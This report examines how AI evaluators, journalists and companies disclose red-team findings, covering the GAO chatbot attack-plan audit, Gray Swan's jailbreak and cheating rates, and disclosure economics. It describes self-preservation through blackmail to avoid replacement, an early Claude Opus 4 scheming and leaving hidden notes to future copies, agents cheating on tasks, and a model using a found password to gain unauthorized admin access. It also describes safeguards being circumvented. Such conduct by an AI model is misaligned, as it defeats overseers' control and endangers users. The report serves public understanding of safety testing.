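The Canadian AI Safety Institute published *What information should AI evaluators share?* through its parent department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada. The guidance recommends as much transparency as possible by default, with exceptions for dangerous data, adversarial methods that would help malicious actors, and test questions that could end up in a model's training data.

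The guidance recommends different levels of disclosure for three audiences. The public should learn what the test was for, which version and settings the evaluators used, how they measured the result, how uncertain it is and whether they had a conflict of interest. Trusted bodies, such as government institutes, can receive more sensitive material under suitable controls. Developers may need the full details of a vulnerability to fix it. When evaluators can't release a dataset, they can still explain how they built and validated it, perhaps with some harmless examples.

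For the jailbreak, the researcher could publish the models affected, the type of harm and the success rate, then give the method to the three companies and a government institute. Ideally, the institute would repeat the attack and confirm publicly that it worked. Readers would still have to trust the institute, but they wouldn't have to rely on the researcher or the companies alone. Arranging this is harder for someone working at home, who may not know anyone at an institute or have the credentials to be taken seriously.

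Evaluators hide test questions to keep scores meaningful rather than to protect the public. If developers train a model on the questions, even by accident, a good score no longer shows how the model would handle new ones. The Canadian institute thinks evaluators would have to withhold a large proportion of the questions to reduce this risk substantially, but the right amount is still under debate. Withholding more questions also makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes in the test.

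### Gray Swan's running scoreboard

Gray Swan publishes results continuously instead of reporting one flaw at a time. By early December 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* had 78 reports on individual models and 17 benchmarks. The benchmarks measure how people could misuse a model, how well its safeguards hold up and how it behaves when it works as an agent. Three of the November reports include these results:

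| Model | Chemical weapons jailbreaks | Biological weapons jailbreaks | Cheating on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

The jailbreak columns give the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and the last column gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated. A low jailbreak percentage can be misleading because attackers can try again. If attempts were independent, Astra's 1.4% rate would give an attacker an even chance of getting past its chemical safeguards after about 50 attempts, and Neon's would take about 12. Real attempts aren't independent, so these figures are only a rough guide.

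Gray Swan also runs public contests, where people compete to break models without knowing which ones they are attacking. A contest from November 16 to 27 drew 4,508 people, who sent 5.7 million messages, and 2.8% of these attempts succeeded. Only about a quarter of the participants broke any model.

The benchmark questions stay private so that they don't end up in training data. Customers can compare models on the same test, but outsiders can't rerun it. The tracker's home page also omits the margins of error that ISED recommends for almost all evaluations. The gap between Astra and Neon is large, but the gap between Astra and Sol might be partly due to chance.

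Gray Swan has close commercial ties to the companies it grades. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that the company helps Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test models before release. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Reflection AI sponsored $300,000 in prizes for a contest that began in October. Gray Swan also runs private contests for developers, sometimes on models without safeguards. Participants in these private contests sign non-disclosure agreements.

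Gray Swan's sales page, *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, offers developers findings "rigorous enough to cite in your model card." The company also sells safety training that makes a model's safeguards harder to remove. In early December, it added tracker results for a version of Nemotron 3.5 Super VL labeled "Gray Swan Cygnet," so it seems to be grading at least one model that carries its own name.

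These ties don't make the scores wrong. Gray Swan has an independence policy for the tracker and says it publishes every result there. It reported that Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated in 18.6% of runs, even though Google DeepMind is a client and a sponsor. But a developer that pays Gray Swan for private testing may learn about flaws that never appear on the tracker.

Transluce also has ties to developers, though indirect ones. Its *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from personal donations by Anthropic employees and 6% from personal donations by OpenAI employees, with nothing directly from AI developers. Those donations are still more than a third of its revenue, but readers can take them into account when they judge what Transluce publishes about either company.

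## How do journalists and public auditors report adversarial tests?

In spring 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, tried to get four popular chatbots to help plan terrorist attacks. According to *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* (Meyer, 2026), they posed as ordinary users, much as a researcher testing a chatbot at home would. Unlike that researcher, they had a senator waiting for the results and a national press ready to cover them.

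### How GAO tested the chatbots

Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, asked GAO to investigate how people could misuse commercially available AI. The audit lasted from December 2025 to October 2026, according to the Associated Press (AP) story *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026).

After talking to experts, GAO chose two scenarios: a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026), a blog post based on GAO's summary, describes the rest of the design. GAO picked the four most used platforms as of April 2026 and randomly assigned two of them to each scenario. It reported each platform's results under a randomly assigned letter from A to D, so the public can't match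 a plan to a product.

The random assignment was probably meant to prevent complaints that GAO had deliberately given one company a harder test than another. It can't show which platform is safer, because each scenario had only two platforms.

Investigators tested each platform once, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). All four platforms produced plans that GAO considered feasible, each in less than 12 hours. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, the agency's summary of its 61-page report, the prompts triggered each platform's safeguards, and the investigators then got around them with common techniques.

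"Triggered" covers different kinds of events. Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026), which relays reporting by MS NOW, adds that all four chatbots refused at first. One platform locked GAO's account, but only after providing the information. Another deleted parts of a conversation, possibly by mistake. Locking an account that late can't keep the information from the user, though it might still help the police catch them.

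GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, including a bomb squad commander from a big-city fire department. It found some errors, such as roads in the wrong place. GAO still called the plans viable, but this was a judgment because nobody could test them by carrying them out.

### What the headlines kept

GAO finished the report on October 16 and released it on Wednesday, November 18. Senator Hassan spoke to reporters the day before the release, and AP and ABC News published their stories within ten minutes of each other soon after 5 a.m. on Wednesday. They had probably received the report early under embargo. ABC News and Raw Story linked to a copy on Hassan's website, and AP's headline began with her planned hearings. Hassan, who had requested the audit and wanted new rules for AI companies, therefore also helped present its results.

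CBS News published a version of the AP story under a different headline, which affected the meaning. AP wrote that a watchdog "gets platforms to plan" attacks. CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* added the words "when asked to," which suggests that a simple request was enough. FedScoop's headline, *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), made clear that this was a test but didn't mention safeguards.

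| Outlet | How the headline describes what happened | Is it clear that someone was testing? | Does it mention safeguards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC News | Models "used to plan" attacks | Yes | Yes |
| AP (Mascaro) | Watchdog "gets platforms to plan" attacks | Yes | No |
| CBS News | Platforms "planned" an attack "when asked to" | No | No |
| FedScoop | Chatbots "produced viable terror plans" | Yes | No |
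| Raw Story | Chatbots "tricked into plotting" bombings | Partly | Yes, as having failed |

ABC's headline was the most complete of the five. Raw Story's described the trickery fairly but mentioned only bombings, although half of the plans were for attacks on the grid.

Accounts of GAO's chatbot tests differed on whether the safeguards had "failed." The Stochastic Parrot's *GAO's Chatbots Produced Attack Plans. The Coverage Split Over the Word "Failed"* (2026), a machine-written comparison of 11 outlets, notes that GAO's written report describes safeguards that activated and were then circumvented. Kevin Walsh, GAO's director of IT and cybersecurity audits, said that they had failed. Both descriptions are defensible. Dille (2026), in *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds*, avoided the problem by writing that the safeguards had failed to prevent investigators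 from developing the plans.

None of the five headlines included GAO's remark that the information "wasn't new." The AP and Raw Story articles also left it out of the text, and neither mentioned that GAO had tested each platform only once. The remark was easy to find, since GAO put it in the short "Fast Facts" at the top of its summary.

Without GAO's statement that the information already existed, readers could easily think that the chatbots had revealed secrets. The rest of GAO's sentence matters just as much. The platforms had turned this information into viable plans "within hours, rather than weeks or months." GAO was worried about how much time and effort a chatbot could save an attacker, so a story that reported only that the information was old would have made the finding sound trivial.

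In addition to GAO's covert test, ABC News reported real-world cases. Authorities said gunmen in Florida and Canada had used AI to plan mass shootings, and Anthropic disclosed that users in Yemen had tried unsuccessfully to build missiles with its model. These cases don't confirm GAO's results, but they show that the misuse GAO simulated isn't purely hypothetical.

### Is one test per platform enough?

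How the U.S. Government Accountability Office (GAO) reports an adversarial test depends on what it wanted to prove. GAO has run covert tests for many years, usually on federal agencies. *Investigative Operations*, its 2007 account of this work, describes how investigators used counterfeit documents to bring radioactive material across the northern and southern U.S. borders. Getting through was enough to prove that border security had a gap, so the investigators didn't need to estimate how often smugglers would succeed.

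The chatbot test follows the same logic. The investigators also had hours to try different prompts, so the test wasn't a single attempt as Gray Swan counts attempts for its jailbreak rates.

The investigators' success with all four platforms is also limited evidence of how likely success was. With an even chance on each platform, they would have succeeded with all four about one time in 16, so a team with GAO's skills probably had a better than even chance. But the test didn't measure how an average user would do, and GAO cautions that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

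One round of testing also can't show a trend. Walsh told reporters that misuse of AI "represents a growing risk to our nation." He may be right, since models are becoming more capable, but showing this would take at least two measurements. The UK AI Security Institute had two for biological misuse, and they suggested that safeguards had become stronger.

### Could a search engine have done the same?

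The companies objected that GAO had no control group, so nobody could tell whether an attacker would have found the same material with a search engine. GAO had already partly conceded this by calling the information old. But if GAO wanted to test whether the safeguards would stop a malicious user, it didn't need a control group, because the companies had built them to refuse such requests even when the material is available online.

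The objection is much stronger against the claim about weeks or months. To measure how much time a chatbot saves, GAO would have needed similar people to plan the same attacks without one. Experts can estimate the difference, and their estimate may well be right, but the test didn't measure it. This claim also matters most for public safety. A chatbot adds little risk if it only repeats what a search would find, but if it does weeks of planning in an afternoon, it could help people who would otherwise have given up.

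A control group would have made the study slower and more expensive. It would also have required GAO to pay people to plan mass murder with ordinary tools, which would be hard for a congressional agency to explain. GAO could more easily have asked experts which parts of the finished plans would have been hard to put together without AI.

### Why GAO didn't name the platforms

GAO wouldn't disclose which chatbot had produced which plan, or how its investigators had bypassed the safeguards. According to Raw Story, the agency wanted to avoid giving would-be attackers a roadmap. That is a good reason to withhold the methods, but a less convincing one for withholding the names. The public already knows that the safeguards failed on all four platforms, and an attacker would learn little from knowing which one had produced a particular plan.

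A better argument for leaving out the names is that one run per platform is too little evidence for a ranking. If GAO had published the names, journalists would probably have compared the four products in headlines, even though two had faced a different scenario from the other two.

The missing model versions are a bigger loss. GAO also redacted information about the models, according to ABC News, and the test dates are unclear. ABC News dates the random assignment to April, Raw Story dates the testing to May, and GAO's summary refers only to spring. OpenAI published its system card for GPT-5.5 in April, so readers can't be sure whether GAO tested that model or an older one.

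Google replied that GAO had tested earlier models and that the company continues to improve them. This is surely true, and by November OpenAI and Anthropic also had newer models. But nobody outside GAO and the companies can check whether the newer models would resist the same techniques. GAO could show whether they do by repeating the test and publishing only the number of platforms the techniques still worked on.

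SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, objected that GAO had used a paid US account, which the company said has a "lower risk profile" and different moderation rules. Free users might therefore face stricter limits, but this is a weak defense because terrorists can also buy subscriptions.

Anthropic didn't dispute that a determined tester can get harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request, but it wrote that it couldn't verify GAO's findings. ABC News reported that GAO shared its findings with the companies on request. Both statements could be true if GAO gave the companies its results but not the full conversations, which a developer would need to see what went wrong. OpenAI gave the least specific reply, welcoming the chance to respond to the findings and acknowledging "the work that remains."

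### When reporters run the test themselves

Reporters can also test chatbots themselves. In October 2025, NBC News reported that it had used a known jailbreak on several OpenAI models and received hundreds of answers with instructions related to explosives and to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It told OpenAI what it had found and didn't publish the prompt. OpenAI replied that such requests violate its usage policies and that it keeps improving its models to reduce the risk.

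NBC named the models it tested, information that GAO later withheld, and ran enough tests to report how often the jailbreak worked on each one. It worked on o4-mini 93% of the time and on GPT-5-mini 49% of the time. OpenAI's two open-weight models complied in 243 of 250 tries. GPT-5, the company's flagship model at the time, refused in all 20 tests.

These figures make the story much more useful because they show that the problem was concentrated in the smaller and downloadable models. They also keep readers from being falsely reassured about GPT-5, since a model that fails one time in ten would still pass all 20 tests about 12% of the time. Even with GPT-5's good result, ChatGPT users could still get bad answers, because ChatGPT switched them to GPT-5-mini once they reached a usage limit.

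The test covered one jailbreak, so the percentages don't measure how safe each model was overall. Reporters also usually can't judge whether a chatbot's instructions would work, and they can't safely test them. NBC consulted outside experts about the danger, whereas GAO had the time and staff to inspect the places named in its plans.

OpenAI has since replaced its closed models with newer ones, but it can't recall the open-weight models from people who have downloaded them. The newer closed models have had weaknesses too, as the UK AI Security Institute found with GPT-5.5.

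### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

For unreleased models, reporters depend mostly on what companies publish. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it disclosed in the model's system card that Apollo Research had advised against releasing an early version, either publicly or internally. Apollo had found that this version schemed and deceived at high rates when deception would help it reach a goal. In some tests, it tried to write self-spreading malware or left hidden notes for future copies of itself.

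TechCrunch put Apollo's advice against release in its headline and specified there that the advice concerned an early version of the model. Without that detail, readers would have thought Anthropic had released a model against its tester's advice. The article also reported that Apollo had used extreme scenarios, that the model's efforts would probably have failed in practice, and that Anthropic said it had fixed a bug in the version Apollo tested.

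Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing advice that was bound to produce bad headlines. But Apollo's warning applied only to the early version, so the public had to rely mainly on Anthropic's claim that the fix had worked. Reporters couldn't compare the two versions because they could test only the released one.

Other outlets led with a different result from the same card. In a fictional scenario, Opus 4 often tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. Anthropic ran this test itself, on a model closer to the one customers received than the discarded version Apollo had advised on. The blackmail made a better story than Apollo's advice, but it was arguably less informative about outside testing because it couldn't show whether an independent group had been satisfied with the model.

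Apollo has continued to test models before release, but inconclusive results, such as its September 2026 results for GPT-6 Astra, are harder to report. An inconclusive test makes a much less attractive headline than a tester's advice against release, although readers need to know about both.

### The report the government didn't publish

Journalists sometimes report that red-team findings exist but haven't been released. In August 2025, Will Knight reported in WIRED on a red-teaming exercise that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, helped organize in October 2024. Over two days at a security conference in Virginia, participants found 139 new ways to make AI systems misbehave. The systems included Meta's open-weight language model Llama. NIST finished a report on the exercise near the end of the Biden administration but didn't publish it.

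The exercise had also tested NIST's own framework for managing AI risks, and participants found some of its categories too vaguely defined to be useful. A participant from Carnegie Mellon University told WIRED on the record that others could have learned from the report how the framework applies to red teaming. Companies were using the framework, so the unpublished findings were relevant beyond the particular products tested.

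NIST's reason for holding the report back is less certain. Unnamed people familiar with the matter told WIRED that it was one of several AI documents NIST withheld for fear of a clash with the incoming Trump administration. NIST and its parent department didn't respond to WIRED's request for comment. The explanation is plausible, since the new administration did want to change the framework, but no published document confirms it.

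In July 2025, shortly before the story appeared, the administration's AI Action Plan had called for a hackathon in which academics would test AI systems for vulnerabilities. NIST's AI center, CAISI, later published detailed evaluations of Chinese models. So the government was still interested in adversarial testing and in publishing some of the results.

GAO works for Congress, so a president's appointees can't shelve its reports as they could a NIST document. This independence may matter more than any detail of method, because a flawed test that the public can read will at least draw criticism, as GAO's did.

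### What reporters can and can't verify

A reporter can test a public model, read a system card closely and ask an expert whether a claim makes sense, but checking a company's reply is much harder. After the GAO report, all four developers said they had strengthened their safeguards since the spring, and journalists could only quote them. Without GAO's prompts, a reporter who failed to get past a newer model's safeguards wouldn't know whether the safeguards had improved or the investigators had been more skillful.

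Companies have an advantage in most stories about red teaming because a test takes months to plan, run and publish, while a company can reply in one sentence that its models have changed. That reply is usually true, but it makes the finding sound out of date even if the weakness remains. Reporters could ask companies for evidence they can check, such as the result of rerunning the original test.

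Companies also control access to the material reporters need for better stories. They decide when a system card comes out, and a reporter who wants to cover a launch may have only a few hours to read more than 100 pages. Stories written that quickly tend to focus on dramatic examples rather than the limits of a test, which often take longer to find and explain. Reporters who depend on a company for interviews and early briefings have a reason to stay on good terms with it, though it is hard to prove that this has softened any particular story.

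Anonymous sources can reveal what companies and governments would rather not disclose, but readers can't tell whether a source knows only part of the story or has a grievance. WIRED's story is easier to assess than many because named participants could describe the exercise, and it relied on unnamed sources only for the reason the report was withheld.

Errors and omissions can also multiply as outlets repeat each other. Raw Story's readers got GAO's findings through MS NOW, and CBS's readers got AP's reporting under a headline that AP hadn't written. Readers can go back to GAO's original findings, but they can't do that when the source is a confidential conversation. If insiders become more afraid to talk after OpenAI's dismissals, reporters will have fewer ways to check what companies choose to publish.

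## Why do companies and testers disclose findings or keep silent?

Companies control most of what reporters and customers learn about tests of their models. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that publishing good results and hiding bad ones can fail as a strategy, even if no law requires disclosure. Their argument assumes that the public knows a result exists, which often isn't true of AI tests.

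### Why silence can look like bad news

Suppose every AI company has had its model tested, everyone knows this, and each company can publish either its true safety score or nothing. Scores are spread evenly from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). If only companies above 0.9 published, the silent ones would average 0.45, and the public would assume that any silent company had scored about that. Every company above 0.45 would then gain by publishing. Once they did, the average among the silent companies would drop to about 0.23, so those above 0.23 would publish too. This would continue until only the very worst had no reason to publish.

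Economists call this process unraveling. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* illustrates it with students who can reveal or hide their grades. Real industries don't always behave this way. In 1998, the main US restaurant association strongly opposed requiring restaurants in Los Angeles County to display their hygiene grades, although Grossman and Milgrom's reasoning implies that nearly all the restaurants should have wanted to display them.

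### When nobody knows whether there was a test

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release wouldn't reduce the firm's future earnings. In one explanation, investors can't tell whether a manager has any information, and a manager who has none can't prove it. Managers with bad news can therefore stay silent without investors knowing that they are withholding anything.

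In the AI example, let *q* be the chance that a company has had its model tested, and suppose that tested companies scoring below a threshold *t* stay silent. The silent companies then fall into two groups. Untested companies make up a share 1 − *q* of all companies, and the public expects them to average 1/2. Tested companies with low scores make up a share *qt* and average *t*/2. Since the public can't tell the groups apart, it gives every silent company their combined average:

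[(1 − *q*) × 1/2 + *qt* × *t*/2] ÷ [(1 − *q*) + *qt*]

A company exactly at the threshold does equally well by publishing or staying silent, so this average must equal *t*. Rearranging gives:

*qt*² + 2(1 − *q*)*t* − (1 − *q*) = 0

| Chance that a company was tested (*q*) | Tested companies stay silent below (*t*) | Share of silent companies that are hiding a score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 29% |
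| 0.9 | 0.24 | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 90% |

As testing becomes more common, silence becomes more suspicious and fewer tested companies benefit from it. But some still hide their findings even when nearly all companies are tested.

Announcing that a test took place, even without the result, gives a company more reason to publish its score. If the public thinks half of all companies have had tests, it will estimate a silent company's score at 0.41, so a company that scored 0.3 does better by staying silent. Once the tester announces that it has tested this company's model, the public knows that the silence isn't due to the lack of a test. If it still expects companies below 0.41 to hide their scores, it will assume that this one scored about 0.21, and the company will prefer to publish its 0.3. Companies with lower scores would then face the same pressure, and unraveling would start again.

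In *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, Dye reached a similar result for investors who might know whether a firm has received information. The more likely they are to know, the worse the news has to be before the firm withholds it.

A company that scores badly has no reason to announce that the test took place. The announcement has to come from the tester, or from the company before it knows the result. This supports the compromise that Charnock and colleagues discuss, in which testers could always disclose the purpose and dates of their work. METR's pilot with four companies instead let any company withdraw without a public announcement.

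### When publishing is costly

In 1983, Robert Verrecchia studied what happens when disclosure has a cost, such as paying for verification or helping a competitor. In Smith's version of the model, a firm publishes its score only if it exceeds the public's estimate for silent firms by at least that cost. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the threshold for publishing is twice the cost, so the bottom fifth of firms stay silent at a cost of 0.1 and all firms do at 0.5.

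In this model the public already knows that every firm has a result, so announcing the test isn't enough to make every firm disclose. Smith also points out that firms would, on average, prefer to commit never to disclose, because they pay the cost without raising the average price investors put on them. This preference might help explain why an industry would oppose a rule that favors its better members. The public may still benefit from the information.

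Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, combine the two approaches by letting the cost vary between firms in ways outsiders can't see. Dye's model is the special case in which disclosure costs either nothing or infinitely much. When they applied their model to managers' earnings forecasts, they found that firms published many negative surprises, which models with a single fixed cost can't explain. The cost of publishing bad news seems to vary widely.

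### Where the models fit AI badly

These models assume that a published score is true and that everyone agrees on what it means, but AI tests often don't produce such a score. For example, METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how the testers counted cheating.

Companies also help choose the tests. If a company commissioned five independent tests, each equally likely to score anywhere from 0 to 1, and published only the best result, the published score would average 0.83, while the average across all the tests would be 0.5. Everything the company published would be true, but a public that didn't know about the other four tests would think far too well of the model.

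Some details are too dangerous to publish, so companies can give a respectable reason for silence that outsiders can't easily check. Unraveling also requires an audience that notices what is missing. A customer who has never heard of the UK AI Security Institute won't think less of a model if its system card doesn't mention the institute.

The idea of a single scale from bad to good perhaps fits red-team findings worst. A finding that a model can break into well-protected computers is bad news about safety, but it also shows that the company has built a very capable model.

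### When a warning informs a rival

*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a lab that has verified evidence of a danger and must decide whether to publish it. Publishing helps defenders prevent an accident that would hurt the whole industry. But dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, so a rival may infer that the lab is ahead and speed up its own research. Labs with a valuable lead lose the most when a rival speeds up, so they stay silent more often. The rival knows this and treats a warning as weaker evidence of progress than it otherwise would.

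As an invented example, suppose 60% of labs with a dangerous finding are advanced, and the rival will speed up only if it thinks the lab is at least 50% likely to be advanced. An advanced lab loses 2 units if the rival speeds up, and any other lab loses 1. Publishing a warning gains a lab 2 units, but preparing it uses up between 0 and 10 units, with all amounts in that range equally likely. In Ding's model, 10% of the advanced labs and 15% of the others then publish, and the rival speeds up after half of the warnings.

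If a government reward raises the benefit of publishing to 3 units, the shares that publish rise to 15% and 22.5%. The rival now speeds up after three quarters of the warnings. There are 50% more warnings, but the rival speeds up more than twice as often. Someone who studied only the published warnings would miss this, because half of them would still come from advanced labs.

Ding also finds that if a lab's only reason to publish is to prevent a shared accident, its voluntary warnings reduce the overall risk, even though they sometimes provoke the rival. This is because the lab would stay silent if it expected the rival's response to cause more danger than the warning prevented. An outside reward can remove this protection, because the lab may then publish for the reward even when it expects the warning to increase the risk.

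This is a theory, and there is little evidence that safety warnings have this effect. Ding notes that OpenAI launched a project on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid motion, within days of hearing rumors of a breakthrough elsewhere. Labs clearly react to signs of a rival's progress, but that rumor wasn't a safety warning.

### What companies gain and lose

Companies can benefit from outside tests without publishing the results. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes practices at the Forum's member companies, which include leading AI developers. Outsiders can check a company's own tests, try different methods, and supply expertise or staff the company lacks. But a company has to publish something to build public confidence in its safety claims, and favorable findings serve this purpose better than unfavorable ones.

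Companies may keep silent to protect their reputation and sales. In its October 2026 prospectus (the document that describes a company to potential shareholders), Anthropic warned that its dispute with the US Department of War could harm its reputation and lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra contractual protections (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Customers might react the same way to a bad red-team finding, but that is an inference.

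Trade secrets are a better-documented reason. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* records that Anthropic withheld its main public sources of training data "to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property." That information concerned how Anthropic built its models, not what testers found, but the two can overlap. The Frontier Model Forum warns that repeating a company's tests may not be feasible if the techniques depend on the company's intellectual property or would expose sensitive information. Anthropic's heavy redactions in METR's November assessment show that trade secrets can also keep testers' evidence from the public.

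The risk of lawsuits could push a company to disclose findings or to withhold them. Bertomeu and colleagues list legal risk as a drawback of both disclosing and withholding information. For an AI company, a published finding could later help prove that it knew about a danger, while withholding the finding could look like a cover-up. It is unclear how often this affects decisions about red-team findings, but Anthropic takes legal and financial risk seriously. It warned investors that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

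Openness about safety can also bring political trouble. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, reports that Anthropic warns its views on safety might attract greater scrutiny or disproportionate regulation. A company could also plausibly publish findings to persuade regulators that it can be trusted without stricter rules, though it would rarely admit that motive.

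### What testers gain and lose

Testers depend on companies for access, so they have a reason to avoid offending them. METR has admitted that its need for good relations affected its drafting, and OpenAI's October dismissals may have made cooperating with testers riskier for company staff. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that people who rely on public information usually can't tell whether anyone softened or withheld negative findings. The paper calls for standard audit terms so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor.

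Money creates a similar problem, even when no fee depends on the result. In the Tech Policy Press proposal for a shared assessment fund, Koivula and Tlaie warn that testers may own shares in a company they assess or hope to work there later. They cite research on financial auditing that found such incentives bias results in management's favor. Their main example is Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron and ignored signs of fraud. The comparison is useful but inexact, since some testers refuse companies' money.

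Testers also need credibility, which they lose if they always praise the companies they test. In March 2026, METR reported that a staff member had found several new weaknesses in Anthropic's internal monitoring during three weeks of attacks on it. Anthropic still gave METR deep access later that year. This is only one relationship, but it suggests that a tester can publish unwelcome findings and be given access again.

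In August, METR reported that attackers had stolen a key to public models and later probed its systems. It believed they hadn't obtained any sensitive information. Companies trust METR with secrets, so they could easily have reacted badly to the report, but they would probably have minded more if they had learned of the attack from someone else.

A dramatic finding can also make a small group famous, so a tester might exaggerate. People who call for more outside testing may benefit from it too. Brundage and many of the co-authors work for organizations that assess AI or promote auditing, including METR and Apollo. They would benefit if companies accepted their arguments, though the arguments may still be right.

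### Journalists, campaigners and governments

Journalists tend to lead with the most frightening claim available. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, called the warnings in Anthropic's prospectus "the wildest IPO risk factors in history" and listed threats to humanity first. Mills only later mentioned incidents that had actually happened, in which four of Anthropic's models gained unauthorized access to real systems during tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to become an administrator, changed settings and accessed someone's personal information. In the headline of *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, CBS News also asked what could possibly go wrong. We can infer fairly safely that outlets write like this because it attracts readers.

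Campaigners and politicians also gain from alarming findings that support what they already want, as Senator Hassan did from GAO's report, but they don't all benefit from the same findings. In AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, complains that Anthropic has focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on current harms such as ordinary chatbot errors. A finding about everyday mistakes would probably be more useful to her than one about bioweapons.

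Governments have to weigh security against openness. The Frontier Model Forum considers outside testers particularly helpful in classified areas, where companies may lack the knowledge or data. A government tester who finds a weakness there may be unable to publish even a general description without revealing classified information.

A government's relations with AI developers can also influence what it discloses. In February 2026, President Trump said he had ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to permit all lawful uses of it. The Department of War also labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A federal court ruled in August that the government had retaliated against the company, but in September a divided appeals panel upheld the label. Although the dispute was unrelated to red-team findings, a government has a reason to publicize the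 failures of a developer it is in conflict with and to keep quiet about those of a developer whose cooperation it wants. There is no direct evidence that either motive has decided what the US government published, though it has released more detail about Chinese models than about American ones.

### Do companies publish alarming findings as marketing?

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The company restricted access to the model and launched Project Glasswing to help defenders fix the flaws. Ding recounts that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later called the presentation "fear-based marketing."

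The suspicion is reasonable, because a warning that a model is dangerously good at hacking is also evidence to customers that it is good at difficult technical work. Anthropic published this warning with summaries of the model's benchmark results. In August, the company disclosed an internal model that appeared to be more powerful than Mythos and said it didn't plan to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Cautious readers could take this as restraint, and investors as a sign that the company had a better model in reserve.

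A reputation for safety is also valuable in other ways. The website The State of AI argues that existential risk has been an "unusually cheap" subject for Anthropic because it distinguishes the company from competitors. It cites a researcher named Coxon, who joined in 2026 because of that reputation. Khlaaf accuses Anthropic of marketing itself with a "veneer of safety."

But companies have also published findings that could make them look careless, which they would hold back if marketing were their main motive. Anthropic voluntarily searched for break-ins by its models and disclosed them. It also published Apollo's advice against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4. OpenAI's account of its own missed warnings is weaker evidence of candor, because Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack.

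Restricting Mythos Preview also presumably cost Anthropic some sales, at least at first. Coxon told the *Wall Street Journal* that Anthropic's safety work was sincere but hard to protect while competitors moved ahead. Altman runs Anthropic's closest competitor and has an obvious interest in making Anthropic's warnings sound like advertising.

Marketing therefore probably explains how companies present alarming findings better than it explains why they publish them. A company can sincerely want to warn people and still choose the most impressive way to do it. A finding can also be true regardless of the company's motive. If Mythos found real vulnerabilities, defenders had to fix them whatever Anthropic hoped to gain.

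### Does a stock-market listing change the balance?

Before Anthropic went public in November 2026, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* included a mock risk disclosure warning that the company's products might cause the collapse of civilization. The real prospectus came fairly close. In it, Anthropic told investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." It also warned that its ability to measure how well its models are aligned might decline because the models were getting better at concealing their objectives. Mills counted 69,800 words in the risk section, compared with 15,600 in Meta's.

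Mills called Anthropic's S-1 filing unusually candid, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought it played down the danger and treated alignment problems as ordinary ones so that Anthropic would sound like a normal company. Both may be right, because a warning can be unusually candid for a prospectus and still be milder than what the same company tells researchers.

What a company discloses depends partly on the audience. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing has little about risks to everyone else. But a prospectus is largely meant to describe risks to investors. A weak safeguard could belong in one because it might lead to lawsuits or lost customers, while a danger that falls mainly on other people may hardly affect the share price.

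Once a company lists on a stock exchange, its managers usually care about its share price, which gives them a new reason to hide bad results, much as in Dye's 1985 model. But hiding results also becomes riskier, because they can face legal claims if they mislead investors. Dye (2013) assumes that even firms with a legal duty to disclose weigh whether to obey it, considering factors such as the likely damages and the chance of being caught. A duty to investors therefore doesn't guarantee that a listed company will publish every important finding.

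The evidence so far is limited. Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk in August, about two months before its prospectus came out, so the approaching listing evidently didn't stop it from publishing bad news. The pressures may be different now that its shares trade. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company has been losing allies in the safety movement that helped create it. If those allies no longer respond to openness with goodwill, Anthropic may have less reason to publish findings that worry shareholders.

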